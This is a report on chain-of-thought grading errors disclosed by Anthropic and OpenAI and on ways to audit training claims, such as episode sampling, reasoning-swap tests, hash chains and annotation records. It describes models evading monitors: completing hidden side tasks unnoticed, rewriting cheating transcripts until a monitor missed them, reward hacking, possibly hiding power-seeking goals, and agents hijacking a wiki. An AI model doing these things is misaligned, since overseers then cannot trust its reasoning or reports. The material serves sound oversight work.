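The larger error was therefore already present in Opus 4.6 when Anthropic disclosed the smaller one. If the affected share was similar to that in Mythos Preview, the true exposure was at least 800 times what the system card disclosed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding the larger error. It reported the one it had found, but had not searched thoroughly enough to find the other. A reader who took the disclosure as a sign that Anthropic had checked and found everything would have been wrong.

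Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the exposure affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote a long chain of thought, compared with roughly zero for previous models. The accidental grading might have contributed, but so might Mythos Preview's greater general ability. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its mathematics performance, which suggests that it was not hiding information in the exact wording. However, a model that had learned to leave information out of its reasoning could still pass that test.

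Mythos Preview could also have inherited guarded reasoning. Early in its training, it learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic acknowledges that some models at the start of this chain had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that training pressure is largely responsible. He thinks Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for the answer shape both. He doesn't think the accidental exposures are the main cause.

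Redwood Research speculates that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking what all their graders could see. It estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, since inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed it. Building a process to catch such errors before training might have taken one person a couple of weeks. Redwood Research acknowledges that these are outsiders' guesses about Anthropic's internal engineering. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case relied little on the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority.

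Anthropic concluded that the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview, which also included faults in monitoring and security, did not pose significant safety risks. But it conceded that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Outsiders must take some of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted part of the passage describing the error to protect its intellectual property. It planned to show the redacted text to some external reviewers.

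### Chain-of-thought grading at OpenAI

In its commentary on Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the same mistake. OpenAI's models often wrote openly in their chain of thought about intending to misbehave, and Redwood Research had heard that staff were working hard to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. OpenAI then disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during the training of several recent models. Neither the models' openness nor what Redwood Research had heard revealed that graders saw the reasoning in a small part of the training.

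OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects chain-of-thought grading and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research reports in its review of the disclosure that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI argued that the mistake had probably done little harm, based on two main pieces of evidence. First, in the comparison described earlier, seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. Second, a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is being deceptive. OpenAI also repeated the training of a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected,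 but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI supported this with experiments on how much chain-of-thought grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had, and the grading did not substantially change the properties tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research's reviewer found this evidence compelling for those properties. Other properties might change more quickly, including the rare mentions of power-seeking goals discussed earlier.

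Overall, the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have felt about deploying the models. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things. A general monitorability score might not detect such a change. If a model mentioned such goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, that would be about 15 episodes per million across the whole run. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

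OpenAI also could not publish the total amount of reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer calls this the most important fact missing from the company's account, because small effects can add up over a long run. The reviewer suggests the training might have involved ten trillion tokens. Even 1.5% of that would be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how grading damages monitorability.

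The reviewer considered three ways to treat these gaps. If a reader assumes the missing facts would probably support OpenAI, its conclusion looks very reasonable. If the reader counts only the evidence OpenAI shared, the case is somewhat weaker, because in several places staff assert that something is fine without showing why. If the reader assumes that OpenAI selected the evidence to persuade people, the account is "absolutely not convincing". The document can therefore be good evidence about whether OpenAI made an honest mistake, while offering almost no evidence against deliberate concealment.

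The reviewer's access helped with the first two approaches more than the third. OpenAI shared an early draft, discussed it in detail and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication. This probably corrected misunderstandings and made the company defend its reasoning. But the added facts also came from OpenAI, and a company that wanted to mislead could have answered falsely.

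Selective reporting is a realistic concern, though there is no evidence of it in this case. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents involving its agents only after others made them public. For example, OpenAI officials knew that agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has since introduced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour and published six reports, which it describes as an initial set, not a full account. An outsider may accept OpenAI's explanation about the wiki and still worry that the company would be equally narrow in deciding which training mistakes to disclose.

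### What disclosed errors reveal about other claims

The errors at Anthropic and OpenAI are known because the companies found and published them. They are good evidence that a developer can sincerely believe it followed a rule when it did not, and that the mistake can persist through several model releases. Voluntary disclosures like these are a poor measure of how often developers lie, because a company that deliberately graded the chain of thought and denied it would have no reason to build a detector and publish the results.

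Comparing companies by the number of errors they admit is misleading, because a developer that has admitted none may have made none, may not have looked, or may have kept quiet. Redwood Research thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their openness while criticising their mistakes. This seems right, because if disclosure brings only embarrassment, a company can protect itself by not searching for errors. SB 53's good-faith exemption reduces the legal risk of admitting an honest mistake. The exemption also requires the original statement to have been reasonable, which might encourage companies to search, because a claim never to have graded the chain of thought is now harder to defend if nobody checked.

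OpenAI still makes such claims. In September 2026 it stated that automated graders do not see the chain of thought. Its detection system gives it better grounds for this claim than it had before, but outsiders don't know how many violations the system would miss. The claim also doesn't cover human graders, or reasoning that a model learned from an older model whose graders did see the chain of thought.

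OpenAI also publishes evidence about the results of its training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, explains that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI has added monitorability results to the system cards of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several older models. It has also released some of the tests for other researchers and developers to use, although some of the evaluations depend on private or restricted data. A good score would suggest that a model's reasoning is still informative, but it wouldn't show that no grader had seen the chain of thought. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored well even though a few of its graders had seen it. Checking the claim about graders requires looking at what the graders received.

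## Inspecting a sample of episodes and what their graders saw

The most direct way to find out what graders received is to read their inputs. A checker draws episodes at random from a list of every episode in the run and examines the exact input each grader received, the score it gave, and the reward that reached the model.

The checker needs to see the input the grader received, because the code shows only what engineers meant to send. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the 147 environments used to train its model. The team first found many kinds of fault in records of the model's attempts rather than in code review. Summary graphs can also mislead. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

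To check a ban on chain-of-thought grading, the checker looks for any of the model's reasoning in the grader's input. To check a claim about debate, the checker looks for both sides' arguments and the judge's verdict, then recalculates the reward. Recalculating the reward also requires the scores of the other attempts at the same task. It would expose a debate that took place but did not affect the reward.

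The checker has to know what counts as a fault. Redwood Research estimated that reading 100 grader inputs would probably have revealed Anthropic's larger error, but this assumes that someone had told the checker that the inputs weren't supposed to include the reasoning.

### How many episodes to draw

Suppose a fault is present in a share p of episodes. One random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore:

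1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the shares that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, treating Anthropic's "less than 0.01%" as 0.01%.

| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance of catching it in 100 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

A random sample of 100 episodes is about as informative for a training run of 100 million episodes as for a run of one million. But reading a sample of 30,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

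If a random sample of 100 episodes contains no violations, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3%. A run the size of Beam's could still contain three million violations. Sampling is much better suited to checking claims about coverage. If a developer says it used debate in 60% of episodes, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within three percentage points of the true figure.

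The formula also assumes that the draws are independent. A hundred attempts at one task are closer to one draw than to a hundred, because they probably all went through the same grading code.

### Where to draw them

Faults cluster by environment because engineers usually write separate code for each one to prepare the grader's input. Anthropic's larger error, for example, affected only three groups of tasks. The checker can therefore stratify the sample, dividing the episodes into groups and drawing some from each. Financial auditors do the same. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the board that oversees auditors of US-listed companies, notes that grouping similar items may reduce the sample an auditor needs.

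Suppose a run has 147 environments, as Zarov and colleagues' did, and the grader sees the reasoning in every episode of one small environment that supplies 0.01% of all episodes. A simple random sample of 3,000 episodes has a 26% chance of including at least one episode from that environment. Drawing 20 episodes from each environment takes 2,940 draws and is certain to include some. If the grader saw the reasoning in only a tenth of that environment's episodes, the 20 drawn from it would still have an 88% chance of including at least one of those affected.

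The checker should also stratify by training stage. Anthropic's smaller error occurred mostly near the end of training. If 0.01% of all episodes broke the rule and all of them fell in the last 1% of the run, the rate there would be 1%, and about 300 draws from that part would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Redwood Research suggests concentrating some of the auditing on influential parts of training like this one. It also makes sense to start a new stratum when the graders or the mixture of tasks change.

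Some episodes within a stratum affect the model more than others. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses groups of attempts in which some pass a weak test and the rest fail. By its formula, if only one of 16 attempts passes, the algorithm reinforces that attempt 15 times as strongly as it would if 15 had passed. The researchers used this to decide which passing attempts to check for cheating during training. On programming tasks, when they started with the groups that had the fewest passes, cheating fell to near zero within about ten steps. Checking groups in random order took about twice as many checks and still left cheating at 36% to 52% late in training.

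These checks changed the rewards during training, so the experiment doesn't measure how well an outsider would do after training. It does give the outsider a reason to sample extra episodes in which one attempt scored far above the others. Every episode should still have some chance of selection, and any estimate for the whole run has to weight each stratum by its size.

### Changing only the reasoning

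If the reward code can open the whole transcript, inspectors may not be able to tell what influenced a reward just by reading. Redwood Research proposes a test that works in this case, which is to change only the chain of thought in an episode and see whether the reward changes.

The checker first runs unaltered episodes through the grading system several times to measure how much its scores vary between runs. Comparing these scores with the recorded ones also helps to show whether the developer supplied the grader it used in training. The checker then replaces the reasoning and scores the episodes again. The replacement should be about as long as the original, because a length penalty could otherwise change the reward even if nothing in the grading system read the reasoning.

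The test is much simpler if the checker can capture what the system sends to the grader. If the ban works, changing the reasoning doesn't change the grader's input. Any difference that reveals the reasoning shows that the ban failed, even if the score is the same. The checker can then use the scores to judge how much the failure mattered.

Otherwise the noise is a serious problem. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that rerunning a model judge with nothing changed altered the outcome for 21.2% of prompts, though the overall score moved by only about a point. A checker who compared averages would miss most of this instability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small, older models on 29 questions and found that 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the judges' inconsistency.

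Turning off the random choice of words doesn't entirely remove this noise. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models re-mark law-exam answers with the randomness off. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement between a model's own marks was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The noise therefore has to be measured for each grader, as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does by submitting duplicate items.

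Detecting small effects requires large samples. In its review of OpenAI's analysis, Redwood Research points out that two graders might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, which could hide a 1% effect caused by seeing the reasoning. A checker would need about 5,300 episodes in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in disagreement from 3% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level.

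Choosing better alterations can reduce that number. Swapping one algebraic derivation for another may not change the score even if the grader reads the reasoning. The checker should also insert reasoning that a grader would be likely to penalize, such as a plan to cheat or a mention of power-seeking goals. Running the same test on a copy of the grader that is deliberately given the reasoning would show whether the alterations change the score enough to detect.

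### Removing the debate or critique

To test a positive claim, the checker instead removes the method by having the same judge score the same answer without the debate transcript. These scores are used in the influence ratio described earlier. If removing the debates changes the rewards no more than rerunning the judge does, there is no sign that the debates influenced the rewards, and the developer may have used the method only nominally.

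Removing a debate also changes the format of the judge's prompt, which can affect the outcome by itself. *Behind Aggregate Scores* switched the judge to a label-only setup while keeping the prompts and responses fixed, and the share of outcomes that changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than in an unchanged rerun. A checker could add a third condition, in which the judge receives a debate about a different problem. This keeps the format roughly the same but removes the relevant arguments. The unrelated debate might also confuse the judge, so this condition is best used alongside simple removal.

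Checking critique-assisted human feedback requires new annotators, because the original ones have already read the critiques. The checker would randomly assign the new annotators to rate responses with or without critiques. Two separate groups would work without critiques, so that the checker can measure how much people ordinarily disagree.

Debate may have been important even if its effect is small near the end of training, because the model may have learned by then to avoid the mistakes that critics used to catch. The checker should therefore re-score episodes from early in the run as well.

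### Scanning every episode

Software can examine far more episodes than people can read. Zarov and colleagues ran an audit every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Their programs searched for known signs of trouble, such as an agent reading the grader's files, and for large clusters of sessions with the same score. The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. The audits led to fixes in 114 collections of environment code, including 60 that had been showing the model some form of the reference answer.

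They were looking for faulty tasks and cheating, but a similar scanner could check an oversight claim, as OpenAI's detection system did. Such a scanner could search every grader's input for passages from the chain of thought, count the episodes with a complete debate, and recalculate every reward from its component scores.

A scanner's mistakes are systematic, however, so examining more episodes doesn't correct them. A scanner that looks for exact passages will miss summaries of the reasoning. One that examines only the text sent to model graders will miss a program that reads the reasoning directly, as some of Anthropic's reward code could.

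An outsider therefore has to test the scanner on known faults. Anthropic did this with a key component of the system it uses to monitor reinforcement learning for misbehaviour by the model. The component detected about 90% of the tested types of cheating often enough to rate them as severe. It did not reliably detect a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it, or completing only the part of a task that would be graded. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of cheating that the component had reliably caught. A single rewrite never brought a type of cheating below the threshold for a severe issue, but up to 50 edits guided by the monitor's reasoning did so for about 40% of the types tested.

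Anthropic chose those tests itself. An outsider should plant faults that the developer doesn't know about, including paraphrased reasoning and reasoning hidden in attached files. The outsider should also confirm that the scanner processed every episode on the list, and should read a random sample of the episodes it passed. If a sample of 300 contains no faults, the fault rate among the passed episodes is probably below 1%.

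### Whether the list is complete

All these checks depend on the list of episodes being complete. If the developer has left out an environment or the final week, a random sample of the rest will not reveal the omission, however large the sample is. The PCAOB describes the same problem in accounting, where an auditor cannot find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones but might find them by starting from shipping documents. Someone checking a training run likewise needs records made for another purpose to find missing episodes.

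The simplest comparison is between the number of episodes listed and the number implied by the step count. Li and colleagues' programming runs used 16 tasks per step, 16 attempts at each, and 40 steps, so a complete list for one run should contain 10,240 episodes. A shortfall may have an innocent explanation, since developers discard attempts when software crashes and some drop groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. The list should therefore include discarded episodes and the reason for each. Otherwise, a developer could leave out embarrassing episodes and say they were discarded.

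Checkpoints show how far training went. If the list ends at step 19,000 but the developer has a checkpoint from step 20,000, the list is missing a thousand steps. The last checkpoint on the list should also match the released model, or be linked to it by a documented later stage. Otherwise the checker may have a complete record of a different run. For an open-weight model, the parameters may offer another clue. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a released model with a reference checkpoint to judge whether particular prompts were used in its reinforcement learning. This might reveal tasks missing from the list, but prompts the model already handled well leave only a weak trace.

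Job records show which programs ran on the company's computers, when, and on how many machines. A three-day training job with no episodes on the list needs an explanation. So does a model grader that handled eight million more requests than the listed episodes and any recorded retries would require.

The developer should hand over the list of episodes and freeze their contents before the checker picks the random numbers. Otherwise, the developer could learn which episodes were selected and alter them to hide problems. Some of the selected grader inputs may be missing. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether treating missing items as faulty would change their conclusion. If the developer claims never to have graded the chain of thought, treating even one missing input as faulty would change the conclusion, so the checker needs other evidence about that episode.

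An engineer's mistake will usually remain visible in all these records, because nobody has tried to remove it. If a team skipped debates for the last two weeks, the gap would probably show in the final strata. To hide fraud, a developer would have to make the list, the step counts, the checkpoints and the job records agree. That takes more work, and probably more people, than deleting a few entries, but it is possible if the developer can still edit all of them when the checker arrives.

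## Tamper-evident logs and the keeping of records

A developer can make its records much harder to rewrite by sending short fingerprints of them to somebody outside the company while training is still going on. An auditor can later check the files against those fingerprints. This is only useful if the records contain the right information.

### What to record

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of claim to record about a training run: the origin of the data, the code and configuration, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate, the type of processor, and details of the run such as its start and end times and fingerprints of its outputs. The paper is mainly about protecting companies that download other people's models and software. Its list doesn't mention graders or reward weights, which matter most for a claim about oversight.

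*FSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, comes closer. Its checklist includes the code version, whether anyone edited the code after saving that version, a fingerprint of the configuration, a record from the program that scored the tasks, and the job scheduler's records. To support a claim about an oversight method, a developer would need at least the following.

| Record | What a checker could use it for |
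|---|---|
| Code version, including unsaved edits | Finding the program that prepared the graders' inputs |
| Configuration and every change to it | Working out which settings applied at each step |
| Identifiers and fingerprints of tasks, demonstrations and labels | Counting the tasks a claim covers and tracing data from older models |
| Each grader's version, prompt and exact input | Seeing whether it received a debate, a critique or the chain of thought |
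| Component scores, reward weights and final rewards | Recalculating rewards and the method's influence |
| Checkpoints | Linking the run to the released model |
| Crashes, restarts and discarded episodes | Explaining gaps in the list of episodes |
| Manual interventions, with the person, time and reason | Finding changes that the code alone would not reveal |

A log that copies the setting "reasoning hidden" from the configuration will repeat any mistake made there, so it should also record the exact input the grader received. A team might improve a grader's prompt and still call the grader "judge 3", so the log should also include a fingerprint of the prompt. If the grader is another company's model, the developer may be able to fingerprint only its inputs and outputs.

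After a crash, engineers usually go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat some of the training. The episodes between that checkpoint and the crash didn't affect the final model, but they should stay in the log, like other discarded episodes.

### Chaining the entries

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

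In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before it:

h_t = H(h_(t−1) ‖ entry_t)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a ledger for training runs and starts the chain with a fingerprint of the untrained model.

Suppose a log has three entries, and the developer later changes the second from "grader received the reasoning" to "grader did not receive the reasoning". The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

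| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Steps 1–1,000: grader did not receive the reasoning | a41c | a41c |
| 2. Steps 1,001–2,000: grader received the reasoning (later changed) | 7be0 | 19d5 |
| 3. Steps 2,001–3,000: grader did not receive the reasoning | c2f8 | e63a |

The third hash depends on the second, so it changes even though the third entry doesn't. An auditor who received c2f8 at the end of training can recompute the chain, get e63a, and know that somebody has altered the log. Deleting or reordering entries also changes the final hash.

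But if c2f8 never left the company, the developer can recalculate the later hashes in almost no time and present e63a as the original. A digital signature alone doesn't prevent this. The developer signs a hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This makes it hard for the developer to deny having approved that hash, but the developer can sign the altered chain just as easily.

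The developer therefore needs an outside timestamp. It sends the latest hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, combines signatures with such timestamps. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) instead publishes hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and keeps the logs private.

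A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time. A developer that timestamps its log every hour has at most an hour to alter an entry unnoticed, while one that does so only at the end of a four-week run has up to four weeks. A developer could also timestamp two different logs and later reveal whichever looks better. To prevent this, it should name one public register before training starts and make each new hash extend the last one published there.

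### Checking one episode among millions

An auditor may have to recompute millions of hashes to check one episode in a hash chain. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes every episode, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains.

If the tree holds four episodes, the developer can prove that episode 3 is one of them by supplying the episode, the hash of episode 4, and the joint hash of episodes 1 and 2. The auditor hashes episode 3, combines the result with the hash of episode 4, combines that with the joint hash, and checks that the final hash matches the root. For a tree of 100 million episodes, the proof needs only 27 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

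This suits the sampling described earlier, because publishing the root commits the developer to the episodes before the checker chooses any. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) make the choice using random numbers generated only after the developer has published the root, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

Details of the hash tree's design can undermine a log's tamper evidence. Xu and colleagues pair the last hash with a copy of itself when the number of hashes is odd, so a list of three documents has the same root as a list in which the third appears twice. A developer using this design would have to commit to the number of episodes separately. Xu and colleagues also compute the dataset's root from the documents' identifiers, not their contents, so somebody could replace a document's text and keep its identifier without changing the root.

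Publishing a file's hash commits the developer to the file's contents without revealing them, but the hash may not hide a short entry. If an entry can only be "reasoning hidden" or "reasoning visible", anyone can hash both and see which one matches. Xu and colleagues prevent such guessing for the model's parameters by adding a secret random number before hashing. The developer can do the same for each log entry and give an auditor the number along with the entry.

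### False entries and missing jobs

None of these methods ensures that a record is true. If the developer writes "debate used" beside an episode that had no debate and obtains a timestamp a minute later, the timestamp will show only that the false entry existed by then and has not been changed since. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their ledger, which they describe as establishing "record integrity rather than proving the computational correctness" of the training.

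The researchers propose that an auditor recompute the dataset's root, replay the hash chain, compare the first and last models with their commitments, and look for contradictions between the ledger and the reported results. A careful forger could pass all four checks. The experiments provide little evidence about the ledger because they mostly tested ways of pricing training data, using small classifiers and 12 training examples per subject. The researchers left outside timestamping to future work.

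Signed claims have the same weakness, because a signature identifies who made a claim but doesn't show whether it is true. *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a position paper by Tan and colleagues, proposes that the developer sign its claims and attach them to the fingerprint of the resulting model. A "promotion gate" then allows, quarantines or blocks the model depending on the evidence. A company could use such a gate to stop the release of any model whose grader records were missing, which might catch a team that had skipped steps. The paper reports no test results. Tan and colleagues plan to try the gate on compromised software packages, malicious model files and models with hidden backdoors, and to measure how much it slows the process down.

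A log may also leave out whole jobs. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately let scientists experiment "off the ledger" and record only the training runs they want someone to verify. This is reasonable for research, where nobody knows the final procedure in advance. But at an AI company, an unrecorded experiment whose graders saw the chain of thought might produce demonstrations used to train the released model.

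The developer can narrow this gap by recording the starting and final checkpoint of every job. If one job ends with checkpoint A and the next starts from checkpoint B, something happened in between. A dishonest developer could still claim that a logged job had produced B. Disproving that would require repeating some of the training or finding the missing job in the computing records.

For finding honest mistakes, it mostly matters that the developer kept the graders' inputs at all. Timestamps help more when people cut corners. A team that skipped two weeks of debates can't fill the gap after someone asks about it, because the new transcripts would have the wrong dates. Planned fraud remains possible, but staff have to write the false records during training, before they know what an auditor will ask, and keep them consistent with everything that happens later.

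### Letting someone else write the log

A separate organisation could do the recording. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that serves as a neutral observer. Engineers submit a model, data and settings. The platform runs the training and produces a signed AI bill of materials, which lists the training inputs and outputs. Engineers can't run their own code on the platform, so they have no ordinary way to skip or falsify the record.

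The tests used one computer with a consumer graphics card. Producing a record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. This was about 3% of the total time for the shortest jobs and 0.2% for the longest. The platform detected changes to the stored files. However, it handles only classification and regression on tables and images, which are much smaller and simpler tasks than a month of reinforcement learning on a large language model.

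The ban on custom code would be the biggest obstacle, because a developer like the one Zarov and colleagues describe, with 147 training environments, writes much of its grading code itself. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that secure hardware might eventually let the platform run such code safely. They also acknowledge that an attacker might break out of the restricted software, bypass the recording or steal the signing key. At present one key signs every record, so anyone who stole it could forge any of them.

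They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. For the largest developers, it may be more realistic for an outside body to run only the recording software inside the developer's data centre. That body would still have to make sure no job could run without the software.

### How much to keep

The text of the episodes takes up little space. At four bytes per token, the ten trillion tokens that Redwood Research suggested for OpenAI's reinforcement learning would come to 40 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives. Storing the graders' inputs separately might double or triple the total, and screenshots from computer-use tasks would add much more, but the storage would still be affordable for a company that can pay for the training.

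In a common training setup, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, including the optimizer state (the running totals needed to resume training). A complete checkpoint of a model with 500 billion parameters would therefore take about 7 terabytes. Saving 100 of them would take about 700 terabytes, and saving one at every step of a hypothetical 10,000-step run would take about 70,000 terabytes.

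A single processor that hashes one gigabyte per second would need almost two hours to hash a 7-terabyte checkpoint. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how to avoid this delay by dividing the data into chunks, hashing them in parallel on the chips used for training, and then hashing the combined results.

Nguyen and colleagues save space by committing to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data, letting the verifier choose a few stretches of training, and deleting the checkpoints from the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17, though their models had at most 500,000 parameters. But nobody can return to the deleted checkpoints when a new question arises. OpenAI discovered its chain-of-thought grading by running a new detector on old training runs, which it couldn't have done if it had kept only hashes.

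A hash can't restore a deleted file. Repeating the training usually won't reproduce a deleted checkpoint exactly, because small rounding differences change the parameters slightly, which produces a completely different hash. The developer can safely delete a file and keep only its hash if the file will remain available elsewhere, as with a public dataset in an archive. It should keep the graders' inputs in full, and at least the checkpoints from the start and end of each training stage.

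Commitments are more useful for limiting what outsiders see. *OVIG* (2026), a system for verifying training, publishes only the roots for large files and stores the files elsewhere. A company could do the same and show the files to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. However, a proof can reveal roughly how many episodes the tree contains. A proof with 27 hashes implies about 67 to 134 million, and OpenAI considers the amount of its reinforcement learning commercially sensitive. It could disguise the number by adding dummy entries, provided the auditor knew which entries were dummies.

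Keeping complete records can conflict with privacy, because the company may have to delete some episodes that contain users' conversations. It could erase an episode's text and secret random number but keep the hash, so that the rest of the tree could still be verified. This might not satisfy privacy law, and the auditor could no longer inspect the episode. The log should therefore record each deletion and the reason for it, to make it harder for the company to use privacy as an excuse for losing evidence.

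### How long the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested these models. Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires developers to give regulators this documentation on request, and requires regulators to keep trade secrets confidential. Article 53 sets no retention period, but Article 54 requires the EU representative of a developer based outside the EU to keep the documentation available for ten years after the model's release on the market. A code of practice that developers may sign to demonstrate compliance sets other periods.

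The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to keep descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after its release. They must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. They must also keep track of key decisions about risk, but the code doesn't specify for how long. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires them to keep old versions of the model's documentation until ten years after release. It also tells them to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations", but doesn't mention deliberate ones.

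The AI Act also sets record-keeping periods for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. Article 19 requires them to keep a system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, but these logs cover the system's use, not its training. Both articles take effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

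American states mostly regulate the documents that developers publish. New York will require developers to keep the unredacted versions for five years, according to the law firm Davis Polk, as California already does. Illinois will require annual independent audits from January 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Developers must keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

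None of these provisions specifically requires a developer to keep its training episodes or its graders' inputs. A company could keep its descriptions for ten years but delete the evidence behind them the day after release. The EU's AI Office can ask for additional information, but the company couldn't supply records it had deleted. Illinois's retention period would suit training records better than a fixed number of years, because it lasts as long as people are using the model. It would also need to cover the use of any later models that learned from that model's outputs, since their developer may have to account for how the earlier model was trained.

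## Where the human and AI feedback came from

A developer's log can show that a preference label entered training, but an annotator may have made that label weeks earlier on another company's software. An outsider checking a claim about critique-assisted feedback, or about debates with human judges, has to trace labels back to the people who made them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that several parties often curate the data. It adds that because companies keep this work closed, nobody can measure whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its annotators received.

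### One label from the queue to the reward model

Suppose a developer promises critique-assisted feedback on answers to medical questions. It sends a question and two responses to a labelling contractor, whose software assigns them to annotator 412. Her screen shows both responses and a model's critique of each. After six minutes she chooses the second response and writes a sentence explaining why. A reviewer approves her label, and the contractor returns it with four other people's labels for the same pair. The developer filters the labels, mixes the rest with labels from other projects, and trains the reward model on them.

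By this point, the entry in the training data may contain only the question, the two responses and the winner, so it looks exactly like an ordinary label. The developer can show that a critique was involved only if it kept the earlier records.

Those records should include informal instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT in 2022. The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions but also answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. If someone in such a room tells annotators to skip the critique when they are busy, a checker who reads only the formal instructions will miss that instruction.

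The records should also include discarded labels. Reflection, for example, kept the three labels out of five that agreed most. When annotators choose between two responses, at least three out of five always agree, so this filter would produce unanimous labels even if all five chose at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets and found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer could show annotators every critique it promised and then discard many of the labels that the critiques had changed.

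The following fields would distinguish annotator 412's label from an ordinary one. For a debate, the displayed text would be the debate transcript.

| Field | What it would help to establish | Who outside the developer could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the labelling screen | Whether it had room for a critique | Contractor and annotators |
| Text displayed, with times | Whether the critique appeared before she chose | Contractor, from interface logs |
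| Time spent and scrolling | Whether she could have read it | Contractor, from interface logs |
| Her choice before and after the critique | Whether it changed her mind | Contractor, if the screen asked for both |
| Model and prompt that produced the critique | Whether it was the promised kind | Usually nobody, unless another company ran the model |
| Review and filtering decisions | Whether her label reached the reward model | Contractor, for its own review only |
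| Project code and pay rate | Whether the developer paid for the longer task | Contractor and annotators |

### Contractors, pay records and annotators

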